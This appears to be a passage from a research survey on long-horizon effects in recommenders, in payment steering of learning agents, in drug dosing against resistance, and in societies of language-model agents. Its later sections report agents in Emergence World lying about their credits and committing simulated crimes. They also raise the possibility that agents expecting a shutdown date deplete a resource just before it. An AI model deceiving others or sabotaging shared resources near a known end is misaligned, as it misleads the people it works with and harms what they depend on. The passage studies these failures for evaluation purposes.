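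To choose p for each user, Saig and Rosenfeld try a few break rates on small groups, train models to predict each person's visits at those rates and fit the curve above. They tested the method on simulated users based on a set of film ratings, and it raised long-term visits by 5.98 per cent compared with never suggesting breaks. Choosing the best of the tried rates for each user raised them by 2.05 per cent. A rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed limit raised them by 5.74 per cent, but only with a limit chosen in hindsight, and a slightly lower limit made breaks harmful. The simulated users followed a step-by-step version of the same model, so the experiment can't show whether real people respond this way.

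### Retention in live tests

Reports from 2025 and 2026 add several live test results. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a test on Kuaishou of a method that assigns value to lasting relationships between viewers and video creators. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest test, with about 12 million users in each group, of a recommender trained to suggest images that people would save and return to. The table compares these two tests with the 2023 Kuaishou test and with Pinterest's 2026 results for rewarding sessions in which people go on to save or download more images.

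| Live test | Length or dates | Change in use | Change in users or retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, time between visits | Over 100 days | App opened 0.45% more often | Daily users +0.2%, day-7 retention +0.063% |
| Kuaishou, viewers and authors | November–December 2024 | Watch time +0.131% | Weekly retention +0.021% |
| Pinterest, return to saved images | April–June 2025 | Time spent +0.39% | Number of people spending time +0.01% |
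| Pinterest, deeper sessions | 3–4 weeks | Time spent +0.10% | Weekly users +0.1% |

The third test shows why use and retention need separate measurements. People spent more time on Pinterest, but the number of people using it hardly changed. All four results come from the companies, which have little reason to publish failed tests.

Even small gains in retention can matter. In the churn example, raising monthly retention from 90 to 90.02 per cent would eventually increase the population by 0.2 per cent. The platforms' figures can't be converted into population changes as directly, because they measure return within a set time, and someone who misses a week may still come back.

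Most of these tests were also short compared with the time users take to respond. Workshop participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15 per cent of it and a four-week test just under half. In the 2023 Kuaishou test, retention gains grew slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply until day 100, though the policy was still learning during that time. Ma doubts that even this test, with results up to day 150, lasted long enough for the population to settle.

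## Incentives and drug doses for populations that adapt

Some controllers change how the members of a population respond, whereas a recommender system changes which users stay. Software agents learn from the payments they receive, and bacteria and cancer cells become resistant to drugs. Each payment or dose therefore acts on a population that earlier ones have altered.

### Paying agents to change their behaviour

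Suppose two agents repeatedly play the Stag Hunt, a game in which each chooses to hunt a stag or gather food alone. Each earns 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter earns nothing and the gatherer earns 4. Both hunting is an equilibrium, and so is both gathering, because neither agent gains by switching alone. Agents that learn from experience often end up gathering.

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, study how a designer can lead such agents to a better outcome by adding payments to their rewards. They assume *Markovian* agents, whose next policy π_{t+1} depends only on their current policy π_t and on the rewards r + u_t. Here r is the agents' own reward and u_t is the payment, which cannot be negative. The designer looks for the payment strategy that maximises

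average over learning rules f of the expected value of [β·G(π_{T+1}) − (C_1 + C_2 + … + C_T)]

G measures how good the agents' final policies are, C_t is the total payment at step t, and β sets how much G matters relative to the payments. The average is over a set of possible learning rules, including the agents' real one. The designer can practise on simulations of every rule in the set but gets only one run with the real agents, who cannot forget what they have learned and start again.

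The objective depends only on the policies at the end of the run. With runs of 500 steps, this gave too weak a signal for training, so Huang and colleagues also rewarded G at every earlier step, which favours reaching the target early. Their trained strategy for the Stag Hunt takes the number of remaining steps as an input, so it does not clearly specify what to do after step 500.

### When steering is possible

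One common learning rule, natural policy gradient, multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that depends on how well it pays:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a) · exp(α·A_t(a))

A_t(a) is the *advantage* of action a, the amount by which its payoff exceeds the agent's current average payoff, with the designer's payments included. The learning rate α sets how fast the agent adapts.

If the designer knows the rule, it can choose payments that make each action's advantage proportional to log(π\*(a)/π_t(a)), up to a constant, where π\* is the target policy. Actions that are too rare then pay more than actions that are too common. Each step closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the logarithms of the current and target probabilities. If that fraction is 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent of the gap remains after 500 steps.

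Huang and colleagues use this construction to prove that payments can bring the agents as close as desired to the best value of G, under four conditions:

- Every action has some probability at the start, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.
- The agents may misjudge the advantages, but on average they respond in the right direction.
- The run is long enough, and the cap on payments is high enough to outweigh the agents' own preferences.
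- Small changes in the policies cause only small changes in G.

A designer that doesn't know the agents' learning rule can still steer them if it identifies the rule early enough to have the steps left to reach the target from wherever the agents are by then. If, at every policy, some payment makes all the candidate rules produce measurably different responses, the number of steps needed to identify the rule grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

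### Why the strategy needs a history

Two groups of agents with the same current policy can react differently to the same payment if they follow different learning rules. Only their past reactions show which rule they follow, so a strategy based only on the current policy cannot adjust to the rule. When there are few candidate rules, the designer can summarise the history as a probability for each rule and update these probabilities after every step.

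Huang and colleagues tested this in the Stag Hunt with agents whose learning rate varied randomly around an average of either 0.7 or 1.0. They compared three strategies. Two each assumed one of these averages, and the third estimated the average from the history. Success meant ending within 0.01 of the best total payoff.

| Strategy | Success, average 0.7 | Cost | Success, average 1.0 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
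| Assumes 0.7 | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Assumes 1.0 | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Uses history | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Assuming that learners were fast kept costs low but usually failed when they were slow. Assuming that they were slow cost almost 50% more than necessary when they were fast. The history-based strategy came close to the better choice in each case. Its task was easy, though, because it observed a sample of the learning rate at every step. With the experiment's standard deviation of 0.3, ten samples typically favour the true average by about 150 to 1.

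A second experiment had ten agents with no rewards of their own, and the designer benefited only if all ten chose action A. Some agents were "avaricious" and learned more slowly when payments exceeded a threshold, so the payments continued for longer. Each agent had one of three possible types, which gives 59,049 combinations, too many to track one by one. The designer therefore spent the first 30 steps choosing payments to reveal the types and the other 470 steering the agents. The chosen payments identified the types almost perfectly in those 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. Weak payments reveal little because an avaricious agent behaves like any other until a payment exceeds its threshold.

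### Short training runs discourage learning about others

Spending 30 steps learning how others behave is worthwhile in a run of 500 steps but not in a run of 40. In *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in Kuhn Poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck. An agent played repeated hands against an unfamiliar opponent with a fixed style, such as a tendency to bluff with the lowest card. The opponent's card is visible only if the hand goes to a showdown, so the agent may have to accept a bet it will probably lose to learn the opponent's style.

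Ma and colleagues trained agents to maximise their winnings over 20, 50, 100 or 150 hands, then tested them over each of these lengths. The table gives average winnings per hand.

| Trained for | Tested over 50 hands | 100 hands | 150 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hands | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| 50 hands | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| 100 hands | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
| 150 hands | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.053 |

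Over 20 hands, the agent trained for 20 did best, winning an average of 0.029 per hand. At every test length, the agent trained for that length came first or tied for first. Many of the gaps are smaller than the reported errors of up to 0.004, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the overall pattern fits the explanation. The averages imply that between hands 51 and 150, the agent trained for 20 hands won about 0.050 per hand and the one trained for 150 won about 0.061. The agent trained for 20 hands had learned to take early winnings, while the other had learned to give some up for information it could use later.

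The experiment combines two causes of failure. One is horizon truncation, because an agent trained for 20 hands had no reason to gather information for use at hand 100. The other is unfamiliar inputs, which may explain part of the agent's later weakness, since it had never seen a history longer than 20 hands.

Discounting had a similar effect in a cooking game where the agent must enter a second room to see what its partner is doing. With a discount factor of 0.9, which gives an effective horizon of 10 steps, the agent didn't learn to enter the room, even though training gave it a bonus for identifying its partner. A factor of 0.99 worked best, and 0.999 made training unstable.

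### Steering very large populations

Tracking every agent's policy becomes impractical in a large population. Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, extend steering to mean field games, where the designer works with the distribution of behaviour across the whole population. One of their payment rules, for agents with no rewards of their own, pays most for whatever is currently too rare:

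payment for an action = (target share − current share) + largest gap between any target and current share

For example, if half of commuters take the bus and the target is 70 per cent, the rule pays 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for taking the bus and −0.2 + 0.2 = 0 for driving. The payments shrink to zero as the population approaches the target.

The theory replaces the Markovian assumption with one about *regret*, the extra reward an agent would have earned over some period by following the best fixed policy. An agent may use any learning method, provided its regret over any stretch of the run grows more slowly than the total number of steps. The condition must hold for every stretch because the designer changes its target as it learns about the environment, and the agents have to adapt each time.

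The designer keeps a set of models that fit its observations and steers towards the policy that would be best under the most favourable of them. If the policy is worse than expected, the new data help to rule out the model used to choose it. The designer changes the target policy only when it has doubled its observations of some situation, so changes become rarer over time.

Widmer and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the designer's average loss per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows, where loss is measured against the best policy that all agents could share. If the agents have no rewards of their own, the average payment also approaches zero. For a simple type of learner, halving the guaranteed upper bound on either average takes about 16 times as many steps.

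If the agents do have rewards of their own, the guarantee for payments is weaker because it covers only the amount paid above a baseline. The baseline tops up every action to the maximum possible reward, so the agents have no reason to prefer one action to another. The average payment above this baseline approaches zero, but the baseline payments can be expensive and continue for as long as the steering does. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper methods may exist.

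This objective counts the outcome at every step, unlike the one for small groups, so it suits long deployments better. But it requires the designer to observe the whole population's behaviour in every round. It also assumes that other agents can affect an agent's rewards but not how it moves between situations. This excludes cases such as drivers physically blocking each other.

### What happens when the payments stop

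Once payments end, the agents respond only to their own rewards, so they can stay at the target only if it is an equilibrium under those rewards. Suppose a lone gatherer in the Stag Hunt earned 6 instead of 4. A hunter would then gain 1 by switching to gathering, so the designer would have to pay at least 1 per hunt indefinitely to keep both agents hunting.

In the original game, agents can keep hunting after payments stop, but only if the payments lasted long enough. If the other agent hunts with probability q, hunting earns 5q on average and gathering earns 2 + 2q, so hunting is better only when q is above two thirds. Suppose both agents start with a 50 per cent chance of hunting, follow natural policy gradient with a learning rate of 0.01 and receive a payment of 1 for every hunt. The table shows what happens if the payments stop after 80 or 110 steps.

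| Payments stop after | Probability of hunting then | Payoff per agent then | Payoff per agent in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 steps | 63% | 3.20 | 2 |
| 110 steps | 70% | 3.47 | 5 |

Both payoffs exclude the payments and are above the starting value of 2.75, so both programmes look successful when they end. After the first programme the agents gradually return to gathering, while after the second they learn to hunt every time. In both cases the agents take more than 500 further steps to get within 1 percentage point of their final behaviour. A designer could tell the two programmes apart by ending each training run with a long period without payments and scoring the agents at the end of it.

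Agents guided to an equilibrium may not stay there after payments stop. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability. Huang and colleagues found that, without steering, learning agents cycled, and that payments could guide them to the equilibrium. With wins and losses of 1 and natural policy gradient, any small deviation left when payments stop grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) per step, where α is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the deviation doubles about every 140 steps.

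Without payments, the ten agents with no rewards of their own would stay at the target, because natural policy gradient leaves their policies unchanged. But if something moved them away from it, they would have no incentive to return.

### How a drug can make cells harder to control

A drug can select for resistant bacteria, because killing the susceptible ones frees the resistant ones from competition. *Dynamic Control of Stochastic Evolution* (Engelhardt, 2019) describes CelluDose, an early dosing controller trained on simulated bacteria in which random mutations create resistant types. CelluDose observes the number of cells of each type and adjusts the dose at regular intervals. Each training run covers a full course of treatment, so the objective leaves out no part of it. Treatment succeeds only if it eliminates every harmful cell within a time limit. Engelhardt reports a 100 per cent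 success rate, but only in simulation.

Some cells also become resistant in response to the drug and can later switch back. An illustrative example starts with 1,000 susceptible cells. In each step with the drug, 60 per cent of susceptible cells die, 10 per cent become resistant and 30 per cent stay susceptible, while the number of resistant cells grows by 20 per cent. In each step without the drug, the number of susceptible cells grows by 20 per cent, while 50 per cent of resistant cells stay resistant, 20 per cent become susceptible and 30 per cent die. The table compares constant treatment with alternating treatment and pauses.

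| Steps | Cells, constant treatment | Cells, alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 240 | 430 |
| 4 | 238 | 205 |
| 10 | 688 | 37 |
| 20 | 4,260 | 4 |

Training on two-step runs would lead to constant treatment, which removes 76 per cent of the cells in those two steps. But 150 of the 240 surviving cells are resistant, and they multiply as long as the drug continues. Under the alternating schedule, 430 cells remain after two steps, but only 50 are resistant.

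As in the fishery, a terminal value can correct the ranking from a short run. If the alternating schedule continues, a resistant cell present at the start of a treatment step eventually has about 5.3 times as many descendants as a susceptible one. Counting each resistant cell as 5.3 susceptible ones gives a final count of 886 for constant treatment and 645 for alternating treatment, so even a two-step run ranks the two treatments correctly.

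### Cells that remember past treatment

Kratz and Adamczyk (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Non-Markovian Cellular Population Dynamics*, add a memory of past exposure, which makes cells become resistant faster when the drug returns. Without memory, the numbers of susceptible cells S and resistant cells R follow

dS/dt = (k_S − a)·S + b·R

dR/dt = a·S + (k_R − b)·R

Here k_S and k_R are the growth rates of susceptible and resistant cells, a is the rate at which susceptible cells become resistant, and b is the rate at which resistant cells become susceptible again. All four rates depend on the dose. The drug kills susceptible cells, while resistant cells grow with the drug and die without it. Researchers have observed this reliance on the drug, called drug addiction, in some cancers.

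When the model includes memory, the rates of change depend on a weighted sum over all past states and doses. The weight of a moment s hours ago is proportional to s^(μ−2), where μ is between 0 and 1 and a smaller μ means a stronger memory. At μ = 0.6, an exposure ten hours ago has about 4 per cent of the weight of one an hour ago, so the influence of old exposures fades slowly and never quite disappears. At μ = 1 the model reduces to the two equations above.

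Kratz and Adamczyk derive that the best treatment always uses either the full dose or none, so their controller makes a yes-or-no decision every 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds. Its reward is the negative of the population's growth rate:

reward at step t = −(1/Δ) · ln(N_t / N_{t−1})

N_t is the total number of cells and Δ is the length of a step. Without discounting, these rewards add up to ln(N_0/N_T)/Δ, which depends only on the total number of cells at the start and end. A run that ends with 240 mostly resistant cells therefore scores better than one that ends with 430 mostly susceptible ones.

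A training run lasts at most 10,000 steps, or 100 simulated hours, and stops early if the population exceeds 150 per cent of its initial size. The discount factor is 0.999, which gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, or 10 hours. Consequences 50 hours later have less than 1 per cent of their full weight.

### What the controller learned

When cells have no memory, the best treatment is known to be applying the drug until the resistant share reaches an upper limit, pausing until it falls to a lower limit, and repeating. With the parameters Kratz and Adamczyk used, the limits were 50.5 and 49.4 per cent. The controller reliably learned this strategy from the population's growth rate alone, without data on the resistant share, which is harder to measure in practice.

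When cells have memory, no exact solution is available for comparison, so it is unclear how close the learned controller came to the best possible treatment. It did better than constant treatment, the best strategy for cells without memory, and a version of that strategy with limits recalculated for each memory strength. The controller started with a long period of treatment, then switched between drug and pause increasingly often, because the cells became resistant faster with each exposure.

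After about 20 hours, the controller was switching as often as the 36-second steps allowed. It still performed well at that rate but could no longer respond to stronger memory by switching faster. A test over several hundred hours would show whether it eventually loses control, but Kratz and Adamczyk describe no test longer than the 100-hour training runs.

A controller trained across a range of cell memory strengths kept reducing the population when the strength changed at random every 20 steps, or 12 simulated minutes. It was less effective at any one strength than a controller trained for that strength alone. The test shows that a controller trained this way can handle variation in memory, which is a different problem from memory that builds up over a long treatment.

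The model is also much simpler than a real patient. The drug reaches or leaves the cells instantly, the cells grow and switch without randomness, and the reward doesn't include side effects or total drug exposure. Kratz and Adamczyk present the work as a proof of concept for future laboratory studies, and they note that switching between a full dose and none may no longer be the best treatment when the patient's well-being is taken into account.

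## Societies of language-model agents

Unlike the agents in the previous section, which adjusted their behaviour by a fixed learning rule, *language-model agents* choose actions by responding to text. At each step, a program gives the model a description of the situation and a record of earlier events, and the model replies with an action, such as a number of fish to catch. Developers usually test these agents on single tasks that take minutes or hours, but a group of them might share a system for months. Most research on such groups uses longer tests without changing how the models are trained, so it can reveal long-run failures but not whether short training caused them.

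### A shared lake for 12 rounds

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates five agents sharing a renewable resource. Each round, every agent privately chooses how much to harvest, and then the agents discuss the result. The remaining stock doubles, up to a limit of 100 units. The game ends after 12 rounds, or earlier if the stock falls below 5 units. Apart from that threshold, the resource works like the doubling lake in the fishery section, so the group can harvest 50 units a round, or 10 per agent, without depleting the stock.

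*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models in the original GovSim experiments sustained the shared resource, and that most failures came from an inability to reason about long-term consequences. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes an optional hint, given to each agent in GovSim, that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount.

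In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed the discussion and the hint, then compared seven ways of prompting the same model. Three have each agent predict what the others will do. Their own method, also called Theory of Scene, has each agent work out a fair division of the task from what everyone can see, then take its own part. They ran 50 games in each of three versions, which describe the same arithmetic as a lake, a pasture or a polluted river. The table gives the average game length as a percentage of 12 rounds.

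| Method | How each agent decides | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Takes the most useful action | 46.5 | 21.3 | 11.7 |
| Focal | Picks the option that stands out | 36.8 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| CFD | Rejects choices based on an arbitrary convention | 84.2 | 49.7 | 43.7 |
| Classic ToM | Predicts the others' actions and responds | 63.3 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| ProAgent | Infers the others' intentions | 29.2 | 11.8 | 8.3 |
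| HypMinds | Tests hypotheses about the others' strategies | 80.7 | 35.8 | 23.0 |
| Theory of Scene | Derives a division of the task | 99.0 | 72.0 | 84.5 |

Predicting what other agents would do often made things worse, because an agent that expects the others to harvest heavily has a reason to harvest first. With ProAgent, every Pollution game ended in the first round. The wording of the task also mattered. Games with Theory of Scene lasted almost the full 12 rounds when the task described fish, but not when it described pasture.

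### One bad round

Yuan and colleagues then extended the game to 120 rounds. In Fishery, the Theory of Scene agents kept harvesting sustainably until near the end, while groups using CFD or HypMinds lost the stock earlier. In the other two versions, half of the Theory of Scene games had ended by round 12 (Pasture) and round 28 (Pollution).

These games collapsed in a single round. In ordinary rounds, the agents took almost exactly half of the stock, which then grew back. In the round that caused the collapse, they took nearly all of it. In their written reasoning, they still divided by the number of agents, but they started from the whole stock instead of the half they could safely take.

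If the risk of collapse were the same in every round, these results would imply a risk of 5.6 per cent per round in Pasture and 2.4 per cent in Pollution. In a 12-round test, these risks would give scores of about 74 and 88 per cent, close to the 72.0 and 84.5 in the table. A constant risk therefore fits both tests. After 120 rounds, it would leave about 0.1 per cent of Pasture games and 5 per cent of Pollution games still running.

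The agents also seem to make this mistake together. A full stock disappears only if all five take 20 units each. If one takes 10 instead, the remaining 10 units double to 20 and the group can recover. If the agents made the mistake independently, each would have to make it in almost half of all rounds to cause a collapse rate of 2.4 per cent. That would contradict the steady harvests in ordinary rounds. Shared mistakes are plausible because all five agents are copies of one model that read nearly the same text.

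Yuan and colleagues ran the long games with one fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and switched off its extended reasoning. A model that checked its plan, or agents that could warn each other, might make fewer such mistakes.

### Why short tests miss rare collapses

If a group has a probability p of irreversible collapse in each round, the chance that it survives T rounds is

(1 − p)^T

| Risk per round | Survive 12 rounds | Survive 120 rounds | Survive 1,200 rounds |
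|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 89% | 30% |
| 1% | 89% | 30% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% | 54% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |

If groups have a 1 per cent risk of collapse per round, a 12-round test looks reassuring, but 70 per cent of them collapse within 120 rounds. The average score makes the problem even harder to see, because most groups that collapse complete several rounds first. The measure in the previous table would give groups with this risk an average of 95 per cent.

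A small sample can easily contain no collapses even when there is a real risk of one. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses five GovSim runs per condition, each lasting at most 12 rounds, which gives at most 60 rounds per condition. A group with a 1 per cent risk of collapse per round would survive all 60 rounds 55 per cent of the time. Even a group with a risk of almost 5 per cent per round would survive them one time in 20, yet only about one in 400 such groups would last 120 rounds.

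A developer would need about 3,400 rounds without a collapse to be 95 per cent confident that at least nine in ten groups would survive 120 rounds. If the risk of collapse is the same in every round, those rounds can come from either 285 short games or 29 long ones. Long games are necessary if the risk might change, for instance because the agents' records grow longer or the stock reaches levels that never occur in short games.

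The risk matters so much because the group cannot recover once the lake is empty. If agents could restock it, they would lose only a few rounds of fishing from the same mistake, and a short test would give a reasonable estimate of the average loss.

### When taking everything is rational

Some collapses near the end of a game are deliberate. If agents know that the game stops after round 120, their best plan is to empty the lake in that round, as described in the fishery section. Yuan and colleagues attribute the late fall in survival for Theory of Scene in Fishery to this final harvest, because the stock was still full when the harvest began.

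A developer can distinguish a planned final harvest from a mistake that can happen in any round by changing the announced end. If the agents believe that the game will last 200 rounds and the developer stops it after 120, the planned harvest should disappear, while the mistake would continue at about the same rate. In deployment, agents that expect a shutdown on a known date might deplete a resource just before that date, even if they had managed the resource well for years.

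*Kant-Q* (2026) removes this incentive during training. Its agents are simple learners, not language models, and they store a value for each action at each stock level. They train on the GovSim fishery with a discount factor of 0.9 per month. Training treats month 12 as a reset, so the stored values still include catches after that month. As the fishery section showed, any discount factor above 0.5 protects a stock that doubles each period. The fish stock survived all 12 months, and each agent caught 120 tons, or 10 a month, which the lake can sustain indefinitely.

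Learners rewarded for the group's total catch also kept the lake's fish stock alive for 12 months. However, they shared the catch unequally, and individual agents took too much in 16 per cent of their monthly decisions, neither of which would show up in a measure of survival alone.

### Limiting what one round can destroy

The rules of the environment can reduce the damage from a mistake. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) includes a shared forest in which each player can take at most an equal share of the stock, and cooperating players take half of that share. At full stock, one defector among 100 players reduces the next round's stock by only about 0.5 per cent. But if all the players defect at once, they destroy the forest permanently. Limits on individuals therefore offer less protection when copies of one model make the same choice.

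A limit on the group's total harvest would be stronger. If software refused any total above half of the stock, the doubling resource could never shrink, and the collapses that Yuan and colleagues describe could not occur. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), GovSim agents write such rules themselves as short programs, which can penalise excessive catches, and then vote on them. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group but voted them down, so an operator may have to impose the limit.

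### Five worlds for 15 days

While GovSim gives agents one decision per round, Emergence World gives them a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools for moving, trading, talking, voting and attacking one another. The agents keep memories and diaries, and die if they run out of energy or if the others vote to remove them. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a study run by Emergence AI, the company that built the platform.

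The researchers started five worlds with ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. The roles, rules and starting resources were identical, and only the language models differed. In the table, crimes are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks. Deceptions are false statements that they could check against the simulation's records.

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Verified deceptions | New articles in the constitution |
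|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 5 | 12 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 12 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose quickly until all had died | 4 | 0 |

The Grok population died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but did not coordinate, and they also died out. All ten Gemini agents survived despite constant violence and arson. The Claude world had no crimes but the most verified deceptions, usually an agent claiming to have no credits left when it still had some. That count excludes 11 cases that the agents had declared as experiments.

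### What changed in the mixed world

The mixed world contained three Gemini, three Grok, two GPT-5-mini and two Claude agents. The table compares crimes as a percentage of all actions.

| Model | In a world of its own | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0.0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call this *normative drift*, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. The change in the Grok agents is large enough to take seriously, but their own world lasted only four days, so the two rates cover different periods. The rise for Claude is based on three crimes in 8,168 actions and could easily be chance.

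The reason for the drop among Grok agents is also uncertain. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to a "low-violation majority", but elsewhere say that the Claude agents lived among a "high-violation majority". Their counts support the first description, because two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The third Gemini agent committed only three, so even copies of one model in the same world behaved very differently.

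If a developer tests a model only among copies of itself, the results may not predict how it behaves in a mixed population. Such a difference would be a form of population response, because each agent reads and reacts to the others' actions.

### Early warnings

Crime counts in the five worlds diverged within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that early measurements could help predict long-run outcomes. An operator could then intervene before the damage became permanent. The suggestion is reasonable but untested, because they identified the early differences after they knew the outcomes. The Grok world had already collapsed by the end of the first week.

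Crime would also have been a poor predictor of survival. Every agent in the GPT-5-mini world died despite little crime, while none died in the Gemini world, where crime was persistent. A useful warning system would also need to track energy and resources, and even then it would work best for gradual problems. In the long GovSim games, the stock was at its usual level just before the fatal round, so an operator would have had to inspect the planned harvests before the software carried them out.

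Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and report that its general character stayed the same, but all the figures come from one representative run per world. They also chose cheaper versions of the models and make no statistical claim about which model is better. The experiment shows what a longer evaluation can reveal, but it cannot show that short training caused any of the outcomes, because it did not compare models trained on runs of different lengths.

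### Months of public operation

AIvilization, an online artificial society, has run for much longer. It opened to the public in late August 2025, and *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on months of activity by tens of thousands of agents. The agents study, work, produce goods and trade. Human users create them and can give them long-term goals or immediate commands.

The economy neither froze nor broke down, and lasting differences in wealth developed. Among 11,856 employed agents, those with more education tended to be richer (rank correlation 0.65). Fan and colleagues note that they built this link into the society by making better jobs require more education.

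The economy is durable partly because no agent can buy up a whole market. A *market maker*, an automatic trading program, holds a stock of each good and a reserve of money, and sets prices so that the stock multiplied by the reserve stays constant. Suppose it holds 100 units and 100 coins, with a product of 10,000. Buying 50 units leaves 50, so the reserve must rise to 200 coins and the purchase costs 100. Buying 90 units would cost 900 coins, and buying 99 would cost 9,900. The price rises without limit as the stock approaches zero, whereas GovSim agents can take the last fish as easily as the first.

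The platform also rejects any action that would push an agent's energy, health or money below zero. Before acting, each agent runs its plan through a simulator that checks for such problems and tries to fix them. These safeguards prevent many of the irreversible mistakes that ended games in GovSim and killed agents in Emergence World.

A short sample of one good's prices can still mislead about the rest of this economy. From 9 to 15 September 2025, the price of fish stayed between 304.4 and 304.8 coins. Over the full period of the market data, its price rose by only 1 per cent, but apples became 184 times as expensive and wood lost half its value.

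AIvilization is only loosely comparable to Emergence World. Its evidence for stability comes from one society, with no comparison society that lacked the safeguards or the human users. People kept giving the agents new goals, so the run does not show how long the agents would have sustained the society on their own.

### A company that can run out of customers

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a test with only one language-model agent, shows how the choice of final score can hide damage to a population. The agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The simulated customers come from 26 groups with different needs, and they join or leave according to price, quality and reputation.

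Only three models finished their best run with more money than they started with, and a simple rule-based program beat every model. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, built a large customer base that fell to zero partway through the simulation. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller base throughout. The score counts only cash on the last day, so a company with no customers can outscore one with thousands. Adding a terminal value for the remaining customers would correct this, as it would for fish left in the lake.

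### Training on longer episodes

Developers have begun to train language-model agents on longer runs, though mostly one agent at a time. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) increases the number of interactions in stages, and lists both multi-agent training and longer tasks as future work. *Long-MDR* (2026) uses a curriculum, as in the training of learned optimisers, to train research agents on runs with more than 75 tool calls, which it describes as substantially longer than in earlier work. For comparison, 120 rounds of GovSim with five agents require 600 decisions.

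*One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains a language model on conversations in which copies of it play all the participants. This gives the model practice with responses to its own behaviour, which training against fixed replies cannot do. Better results at the training length do not show whether the gains last in much longer runs.

Rare collapses are especially hard to train away. Suppose the risk is 0.1 per cent per round and each training game lasts 12 rounds. A batch of 64 games would then contain no collapse 46 per cent of the time, so nearly half of the updates would not train the model to avoid the mistake. Yet 70 per cent of groups would collapse within 1,200 rounds. Training could penalise the mistake more often by starting games from situations that have led to it before, or by penalising a harvest that would have emptied the lake even when the software blocks it.

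A developer could check whether a gain lasts by running the trained group for ten times its training length and comparing the collapse rate per round within the training length to the rate afterwards. A higher rate later would suggest that long histories or unfamiliar states weaken what the agents learned, while a constant rate would point to a rare mistake present from the start.
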